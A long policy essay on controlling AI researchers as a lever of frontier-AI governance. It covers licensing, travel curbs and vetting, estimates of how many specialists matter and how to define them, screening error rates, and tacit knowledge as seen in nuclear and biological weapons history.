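# Controls on AI researchers: licensing, monitoring and restricting people with specialist skills

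## What it means to control people instead of chips or models

Controls on AI researchers are laws and official measures that limit what people with specialist skills in artificial intelligence may work on, what they may see, whom they may work for and where they may travel. Governments have applied similar rules to nuclear scientists and defence engineers for decades. The rules are newer in AI, and most of the policy literature leaves them out. Proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of developing them) usually focus on computer chips, finished models or the companies that make the models. The people who know how to build the systems drew more attention in 2025 and 2026, partly because better methods let developers reach the same result with fewer chips, and until very recently only people found better methods.

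### What goes into a frontier AI system

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the computing power that trains, tests and runs the system, and at the frontier it comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Data is the text, images and other material from which the system learns. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs and treats talent as a secondary input, since it takes people to produce the other three and make them work together. One of its examples is the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's large language models are based. Its inventors had a new idea, but they used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers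 already had.

Ideas of that sort drive algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Nobody knows the true rate very well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at about sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. Over two years, the lowest of those estimates would reduce the compute needed ninefold and the highest 3,600-fold.

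The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this in effect gives a developer fifteen times as much compute each year. If compute were frozen, it seems the threefold gain would remain.

A cap on compute might also hold back much of what looks like progress in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to Transformers from an older kind of network, and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both depends on scale. If this is right, a separate rule about people would add less than the headline rates of progress suggest.

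### Rules about people, and rules about other things

A talent-based control is a rule that applies to a person, rather than a chip, model or company, because of what that person knows or can do. For example, in 2026 Chinese government agencies began telling some startup founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they need approval before travelling abroad, as The Straits Times reported in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict by judging how much each person matters to the country, not only by rank or employer, so a restricted engineer who left DeepSeek would presumably still need approval.

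Illinois's legislature has passed a bill that places a duty on companies by requiring yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The developer must arrange the audit, but its engineers can work, travel and change jobs as before. Export controls on chips, by contrast, apply to hardware. The US Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and by May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

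A model licence applies to the trained system. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading American developer, that it would need a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any country or to release them to any foreign person. A presidential order ten days earlier had expressly not authorised mandatory licensing of AI models, so the department used export law. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a licensing system for "AI developers", but the term there means whoever trains a large model, usually a company, and individual engineers would not need a licence.

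The Anthropic case also shows how a rule about a model can become a rule about people. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made clear. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the settlement covered only those two models and that the government could impose the same controls on any other laboratory.

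Talent-based controls come in five main forms. A personal licence is official permission that a person needs to do a defined kind of work, as a doctor does to treat patients. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before granting access to sensitive material. Limits on movement and employment include exit controls, which require people to get permission to leave the country, and bars on joining a foreign or competing employer. Registration puts specialists on an official list, and monitoring lets an authority follow what they are working on. Research bans forbid everyone from doing certain kinds of research.

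### Two aims that can work against each other

Governments might want such controls for two different reasons. One is to prevent anyone, including their own laboratories, from building dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with this aim, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the most dangerous research everywhere. The other reason is to keep know-how from a rival state while work at home continues, perhaps faster. China's travel rules serve this purpose. Both aims can call for the same controls, so an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

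Exit controls on AI specialists can make a ban on AI research harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are keeping such a ban, and ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Its suggestions for encouraging whistleblowers include offering asylum to them and their families. But in September 2026 China widened its travel rules, and the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA (*Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). The rule helps protect secrets, because an executive whose children are in China is likely to come back. It also badly hampers inspectors looking for hidden projects, because insiders have less reason to talk if their families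 cannot leave to take up asylum.

Secrecy raises the same difficulty more generally. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether tight security at AI laboratories might be harmful because it stops other countries from seeing what happens inside them. Conversely, Scher and colleagues concede that inspections under their treaty could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. A government concerned mainly with keeping its lead would see both as reasons to refuse the treaty.

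### Why most proposals chose compute

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out what became the standard case for governing AI through chips. Large AI data centres are detectable, since they can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a research paper once it is online. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs to AI on the same four properties.

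| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements from early 2024, not measurements, and chips have since proved harder to control than the row of "high" ratings implies. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented restricted chips through data centres abroad until the Commerce Department acted against the practice in November 2026. That month the department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that its agents had investigated for suspected smuggling.

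Even so, people are harder to control than chips on all four properties. A researcher may be easy to find through a name, an employer and usually a list of publications, but nobody can observe what that researcher is thinking about. A state can confiscate a chip, but a researcher barred from a laboratory keeps their knowledge. Measurement is the weakest point, because skill has no unit comparable to operations per second. Sastry and colleagues note that citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. A regulator can write a rule for every training run above a certain number of operations, but a rule for engineers has to rest on job titles, employers or somebody's opinion. Unlike hardware, people also have rights, and the same paper says that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought "rightly" limit how far governments may govern talent.

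The table still lends some support to talent controls, because people rate above algorithms on both detectability and excludability. If a government is worried about the spread of better methods, it may find researchers easier to control than the methods themselves.

Controlling people matters more as chip controls weaken. *The Closing Window* describes two effects of algorithmic progress. A legal limit on training compute has to keep falling, because each year a smaller training run produces an equally dangerous model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its level within two years. Training such a model also takes less hardware, so clusters that nobody monitors come closer to being sufficient. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

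Research can stay under the limits on chips more easily than training can. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so on those figures roughly half or more of such work could escape its chip rules. But Scher notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale, so a researcher who wants to know whether an idea advances the frontier needs far more chips and becomes easier to notice.

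Barnett and Scher pointed to this gap in a research agenda in May 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They observe that policy thinking has concentrated on compute and on security against theft, and they call human expertise a neglected "critical node" that could matter especially if compute controls prove insufficient. They do not propose a scheme, but they ask whether immigration law could draw experts to the countries that join a halt and keep them there, whether monitoring could confirm that experts are not doing dangerous work without exposing everything else they do, and what governments can learn from the effort to keep former Soviet scientists out of nuclear weapons work. They also acknowledge that controls on experts might stop being useful if AI systems make human experts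 largely obsolete.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for controlling people runs like this:

1. The people who can advance frontier AI are few.
2. Nobody can obtain their skill without them.
3. A state can find these people and bind them to its rules.
4. The gain from doing so exceeds the cost.

The argument needs all four. The small number of people is the easiest to accept, at least roughly, since Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands plausible. But a small group is worth controlling only if its skill is hard to get in other ways. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and personal contact and cannot get from written instructions. The more of the skill that published papers or AI systems can supply, the less a government gains by controlling the people who have it.

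Finding specialists and restricting them are separate problems. China's rules suggest that a determined state can restrict specialists it has already identified, most of whom work at famous companies. The rules provide little evidence about whether a state could find or restrict an unknown person working quietly with a few rented chips.

The usual warning about these controls is that they drive away the people they are meant to keep. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and argues that treating them all as suspects would send talent to competitors. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, expects exclusion by nationality to speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity. The Federation of American Scientists describes how a government might drive away a single researcher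 by refusing funding on security grounds. The researcher still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, conceivably from a hostile state. These three arguments about incentives make the danger plausible, but they don't establish how many people would leave.

How strong the premises must be depends on the aim. A government that wants to slow a rival can benefit from imperfect controls, because a year's delay is useful even if some experts evade them. A government that wants to stop anyone from building dangerous AI has to worry about every expert who remains unrestricted, including those in countries that never agreed to the rules. It has to assume that nearly every state with capable researchers can and will find and restrict them, which is much harder to believe than that one state can.

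## Who counts as a specialist, and how many there are

Estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI range from under 150 to tens of millions. The lowest figure covers people whom one laboratory head would trust to run a very expensive training project, and the highest covers nearly everyone with basic technical knowledge of the field. The premise that the relevant people are few holds only if the group is defined narrowly. A government that wants to control specialists therefore has to choose a group and define it clearly enough for an official to decide whether a particular person belongs to it.

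### Counting the people who build frontier models

Scher and colleagues give an unusually detailed estimate in the notes to their draft treaty, putting the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They start with the people whom companies credit by name when they release a model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 559. The Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The six lists total 2,708. Scher and colleagues round this up to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies may have capable staff too.

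Nearly half of that total is an allowance for companies whose staff could not be counted. The rest depends on whom each company chooses to credit. DeepSeek sorts its contributors by role, and *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, used those labels. Of the roughly 200 people on the V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, and 17 worked in business and compliance. A regulator probably wouldn't care about the last two groups, which make up about a quarter of the list.

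Google's author lists show how unstable the method is. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report names 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica story relayed in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Replacing the Gemini 1.5 list with this one raises the six companies' total from 2,708 to 4,868, which is close to the estimate of 5,000 without counting Anthropic or xAI. Google may have put more people on the project or given credit more generously, and we can't tell which from the list alone. The number of technical staff could therefore be well above 5,000 without the number of important researchers having changed much.

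Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. Luan estimated that he would give "a giant dollar amount of compute" to fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. This is one executive's opinion about whom he would trust, and people mostly earn that trust by having done the job before. But DeepSeek's papers are consistent with a small core. Zegart and Johnston found that only 31 people contributed to all five of the company's papers up to February 2025, and the paper on its R1 model lists 18 core contributors out of 194.

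OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a far larger number in August 2025, guessing that "tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands" of people in the world could do this kind of work (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He had a motive for saying so, since Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and he was arguing that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". But the two guesses are compatible, because Luan was counting people with a record of success, while Altman was counting people with the ability, most of whom have never had the chance to use it. If both are roughly right, a rule that removed Luan's 150 from the field would slow development only until some of the people Altman was counting had gained the same experience.

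### The wider circles

Outside the companies, Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but attendance is a loose measure of expertise. The best-known series comes from Stanford's AI Index and is republished in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026). It adds up participants at a set of conferences, including those who join online. Such a total presumably counts someone who goes to three conferences three times. It also includes students and curious outsiders, but omits engineers who work on secret projects and don't attend.

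Scher and colleagues put the figure for hardware at about a million. They added up the employees of ten companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment and got 896,000. That total includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. Scher and colleagues suspect that there are only a few thousand crucial chip researchers.

The estimated number of people with basic skills ranges from several million to tens of millions. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning. Developers had put about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub by 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These are counts of accounts, enrolments and projects, so they are a poor guide to who could do original work, but they show that entry-level knowledge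 has spread too widely for any government to withdraw it.

A newer estimate falls in the middle, at 519,000 people developing AI systems in the United States in March 2026. It comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), by Rathinam and Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They trained a program to recognise job advertisements for AI development, then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people working in it. The method assumes that advertised jobs resemble filled ones, which nobody has tested directly for AI. CSET's older method, which counted everyone in 54 occupations it had linked to AI, would have given nearly 28 million.

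Changing the definition thus cut the estimate of the American AI workforce by a factor of more than fifty. The smaller estimate is still about a hundred times the one for staff at the top companies, because it includes anyone who builds or deploys an AI system, such as an engineer adapting a model to detect fraud at a bank. Scher treats tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers worldwide who are relevant to frontier development. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but no one has derived the figure by counting people.

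### Writing a definition

The draft treaty allows inspectors to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who now work in "adjacent areas", but it does not define who counts as a specialist, and it lets each member country decide which areas are adjacent. A law that requires a licence or forbids travel has to be more exact, because people need to know whether it applies to them. Lawmakers could define specialists by their degree in the field, publications, job title, employer, or access to model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which are enough to run it) or to compute. The table applies each criterion to five invented people.

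| Person | Degree | Publications | Job title | Employer | Access to weights | Access to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught engineer who writes training code at a leading laboratory | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Depends on role | Caught |
| Doctoral student with eight GPUs | Missed until graduation | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed if the limit is 16 chips |
| Data engineer at a leading laboratory | Probably caught | Missed | Depends on the list | Caught | Depends on role | Depends on role |
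| Researcher who has left the field | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Designer of AI chips | Depends on subject | Depends on subject | Depends on the list | Caught only if chip companies count | Missed | Missed |

Degrees and publications have the advantage of staying with a person who changes jobs, but they are poor guides to importance. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 265 people listed as authors on the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model and found an average of 4,403 citations each, raised by a few famous scientists, but a median of 338. A legal threshold of 1,000 citations would miss more than half of the team behind one of the most important models of 2024, and it would include many professors who have never worked on a large model. A researcher could also stay below any threshold by not publishing.

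Job titles are easy to check, but employers choose them and can change them. Jobs with the same title can also involve very different work. Rathinam and Kinoshita found that 94 percent of advertisements for machine learning engineers involved AI development, against 66 percent for general AI engineers and 52 percent for data scientists. Data scientist was also the most common occupation among the AI development jobs. Leaving it off a list of titles would miss the largest group, although including it would wrongly count nearly half of data scientists. Official statistics are coarser still, and often put AI specialists in a broad information technology category, according to the European think tank interface.

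A rule based on employers is the simplest to run, since a regulator could name a dozen companies and require each to supply a staff list. But it would cover many people who know little about training models. By Epoch AI's count, sales and related work made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 percent of OpenAI's, although some of those jobs are technical and involve helping customers use the models. The rule would also stop covering people as soon as they resigned, even though they would still have their specialist knowledge.

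A law can grade risk by who has access to a model's weights. Just Security proposes light checks for most laboratory staff, closer ones for people who use unreleased models, and the strictest for the few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards. This approach works well for protecting secrets but much less well for preventing anyone from building a dangerous system. A systems administrator may be able to copy the weights without knowing how to train a model, while the researcher who invented the training method may never need access to them.

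The doctoral student is the hardest case. Eight GPUs are enough for about half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites, which is below the draft treaty's limit of sixteen chips. Lowering the limit would formally cover the student, but Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world, so the rule would mostly apply to students who report themselves.

Another option is to classify people by the work they do. CSET's *Defining the AI Workforce* (2026) counts a job if it contributes directly to the technical development of an AI system and requires skills specific to AI. This includes a project manager on a model-building team but not a cloud database administrator. The test classifies data engineers better than any criterion in the table, because it separates those who prepare training data from those who maintain billing records. The drawback is that someone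 has to read a description of each person's duties, usually written by the employer, and read it again when the duties change.

Controls on individual chip designers may be unnecessary. The draft treaty would restrict research into better AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring the manufacturers would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. A few rogue designers would find it very hard to build a chip factory by themselves.

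The most workable definition is probably a list of employers, limited to staff who do relevant work and extended to cover them for some years after they leave. It would cover most of the people who build frontier models now, but it would miss students. That would be a serious gap for a government trying to stop all dangerous research, though a minor one if the aim is to protect its companies' secrets.

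### What happens when the test is wrong

Any definition will misclassify some people, and when the people sought are rare, those wrongly flagged can outnumber those correctly flagged. Suppose a government screens the 70,000 conference attendees for 500 who matter to frontier development, using a test that catches 90 percent of the 500 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. All of these numbers except the 70,000 are invented. The test would correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 3,475. Only about 11 percent of those flagged would be people the government wanted, and the test would miss 50 of the 500.

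The result is poor because the pool contains 139 other people for every one who matters. If all 500 worked at the leading companies and the government applied the same test only to those companies' 5,000 staff, it would flag 450 people correctly and 225 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags would be right. But it could not find anybody outside those companies.

CSET's program for sorting job advertisements shows how such a test performs in practice. Rathinam and Kinoshita checked it against 108 advertisements that people had labelled by hand. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63, so 86 percent of its flags were right. That figure is high partly because AI development jobs made up 42 percent of the sample. With the same error rates, a search for 500 people among 70,000 would produce about 8,200 flags, roughly 6 percent of them right. The program makes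 far fewer mistakes on ordinary advertisements, most of which have nothing to do with AI. But a crowd at an AI conference is more like the harder, hand-labelled sample, since nearly everyone there works on something that sounds relevant.

The harm from these errors depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. Short interviews with the 3,475 people flagged by mistake would cost money and inconvenience them, while a travel ban would confine them for no benefit.

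### How fast the pool changes

Any list of specialists would go out of date quickly. Rathinam and Kinoshita counted about 1.6 million American advertisements for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, and 331,445 of them, about a fifth, appeared in 2025. Some were presumably for posts that employers never meant to fill, but these are unlikely to explain all the growth.

The same growth has happened inside one company, DeepSeek. In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart added two newer DeepSeek papers to the original five and found that the number of authors had risen from 223 to 356 in a year. The group credited on every paper still had 31 members. Nobody can join that group later, because its members must have worked on the earliest papers, so its steady size suggests that DeepSeek kept nearly all of its core researchers. A register of the company's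 researchers would have needed well over a hundred new entries that year, but the most important people on it would have hardly changed.

Where specialists work is also changing. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there fell by 89 percent between 2017 and the latest count, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply that a year earlier the flow was still a little over half its 2017 level. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers were still arriving than leaving in April 2026. India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in the data ThePrint reported for 2025, more than double Canada's, although AI skills appear in Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average.

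Many AI researchers at American institutions studied in other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked researchers through their conference papers. According to its figures, cited by Just Security, 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Seventy-two percent of these China-educated researchers worked at American institutions. An American rule that excluded Chinese nationals would therefore deprive American laboratories of many researchers.

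### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's staff have very different backgrounds, partly because a study of one Chinese company tends to find people who stayed in China or went back. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, to trace the career affiliations of 223 DeepSeek authors, and found records for 201. Of these, 111 had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions, and 197 had been at a Chinese institution at some point. Only 49, about a quarter, had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent one year in the United States.

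The update found much the same in the larger group. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 core members had done so, so foreign experience seems to be more common among core members than among the other authors. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited group in the pool. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make a person more likely to remain there.

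These career histories probably contain mistakes. The first study lists some of DeepSeek's authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company, both unlikely employers for people who build language models. A catalogue that matches authors by name can easily merge two people who share one, especially a common Chinese name written in Roman letters. The main finding could still hold despite many such errors, because mistaken matches would tend to add foreign affiliations. Errors would matter much more if an official used the same data to decide whether one person may travel or hold a job.

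If the broad pattern is right, more than half of DeepSeek's researchers were never within reach of American controls on study and employment. Those who did pass through the United States were hard to notice as a group, because the 49 in the first study were connected with 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had hosted more than three of them.

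## Tacit knowledge: whether the skill can be had without the person

Controlling a small group of specialists achieves little if other people can learn the same skills from a library. How much they can learn that way depends on how much of the skill is codified, meaning put into words, symbols or computer files. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two sociologists of technology, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit (or codified) knowledge as knowledge that can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody could, so people have to learn it from each other or through practice.

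Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, so someone who has memorised a correct explanation of balance and steering will still fall off at first. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that even using a bread machine, which comes with a manual, takes some tacit skill. If he is right, nearly all practical work involves some tacit knowledge, so finding a little in AI research wouldn't show much. A government needs to know how long a rival would take to replace the missing skill, and whether the rival could do so without hiring anyone who already has it.

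### Nuclear weapons: judgement and copying

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would in a limited sense have uninvented the bomb. Their evidence includes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, described in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. By the 1980s American designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but the programs were approximations, and designers were fairly pleased if a test came within 25 percent of the predicted yield. They still relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which flaws in a component mattered. One designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but was unable to do so.

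New nuclear weapon designers acquired judgement by working beside older ones. A physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. The interviewees had a reason to exaggerate the importance of their skill, since most laboratory staff opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that testing kept irreplaceable skills alive. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. They also concede that nearly all their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and that the physics of a crude bomb leaves more room for error.

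The history of copying bombs is a better test because it doesn't depend on designers' opinions of themselves. If documents were enough, a country with the plans and materials could build a bomb quickly.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
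| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took slightly longer than the Americans to build one, and its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

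Plans alone did not produce a quick bomb, but the record is less clear about how much experienced people helped. Britain had experienced staff and took as long as France, which had nobody from an earlier design team. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was short of money for plutonium and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled workers. Still, it gives little support to the idea that hiring a rival's experts saves many years.

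All five countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took much of the time, so MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to say how many years weapons design takes by itself. The clearest case they describe is Livermore, a second American laboratory that opened in September 1952. Its staff could read the Los Alamos records and draw on the national stock of nuclear material, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing, and they had no success until March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened. Some of the delay came from Livermore's choice to try an unproven kind of fuel instead of copying Los Alamos.

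A pause in US nuclear testing also provides a little evidence about what happens when practice stops. The pause lasted three years from 1958, and several senior designers left towards the end. Interviewees recalled that the remaining staff, especially the younger ones, came to trust their computer programs too readily. The designers still knew how to make a bomb, but they had become worse at recognising their own errors. When testing resumed, it showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

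### Biological weapons: recipes without results

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reached a similar conclusion about germ weapons, which many officials had thought easy to make because the materials and the science are widely available. She interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes and described some of the results in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s the Soviet Union opened a laboratory called Vector and staffed it with excellent virologists who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with trainers from an older weapons facility. American scientists, who started with no one to teach them, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. These are recollections, and "enough" is a loose standard, but the gap suggests that experienced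 teachers can save a great deal of time.

Skill with one microbe helps surprisingly little with another, so a group that fails with anthrax and switches to plague has to start learning again. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Philip Egert recounts this case in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), a set of book reviews in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. He also mentions a controversial bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article.

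Much of the failure came from poor management. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that expertise and information did not guarantee success, because a programme also had to organise its staff to learn from one another. Secret programmes did this badly, since secrecy limits who may talk to whom. A government that hid an AI project from inspectors would probably have the same problem, even if it recruited very good people.

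The Soviet biological weapons programme suffered from rigid planning, shortages and faked results, yet Eden and colleagues note that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax, which shows how far a patient state can get despite such problems. Biology is also probably a worst case for anyone working from instructions, because microbes change and react to humidity, water and handling in ways that nobody can fully record. A computer program behaves much more predictably when copied to another machine.

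### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn whether people without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the job to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden later took Pipkorn's place. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the project, known as the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They worked inside the laboratory with security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment someone thought of it.

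By April 1967 the physicists had designed a plutonium bomb of the harder, implosion type. They could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but they thought the plutonium bomb had more potential and was a more interesting problem. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious, because two Livermore reviewers wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures. Censors have removed so much of the review that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

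If Frank was right, three outsiders matched the explicit part of the Manhattan Project in about three years of part-time work. They were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

Nobody built the device, and the experiment's rules left out engineering and fabrication, where the Soviet and British teams had struggled most, with explosives that shrank unevenly in their moulds and detonators that had to fire together. Producing the plutonium alone would have required several hundred employees and a plant costing about $60 million. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that secrecy about design would not hold for long, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a country could have turned the drawings into a weapon without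 years of practice.

### Codified and tacit knowledge in machine learning

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be built into a machine. Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later automated the steps, and now a new user only needs training on the machine.

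Machine learning researchers have recorded and shared more of their knowledge than weapons designers ever did. They publish papers with their code, universities put their courses online, and several companies let anyone download a finished model. Code is an unusually complete record of a method because a computer carries out the instructions exactly as written. Someone who downloads an open model has a working system straight away, without help from the people who trained it, whereas Fuchs could not have given the Soviet Union anything comparable.

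Training a better model than the ones available for download is harder. Part of the skill is knowing which ideas will still work in a much larger model, and a published recipe can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, discusses a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. The rule recommended too little data, partly because the experiments behind it were small. At that scale it gives nearly the same results as the better rule that replaced it in 2022, and the two diverge only in larger models. A reader with the 2020 paper and a few chips could not have noticed the mistake. But the correction was also published, so this piece of experience was available to everyone within two years.

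Another part is keeping a very large training job running. The model may not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many and keep them all busy. The methods are largely public, but people can only practise them on a large cluster. One of them, ZeRO, took almost no computation to develop, but its inventors still used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

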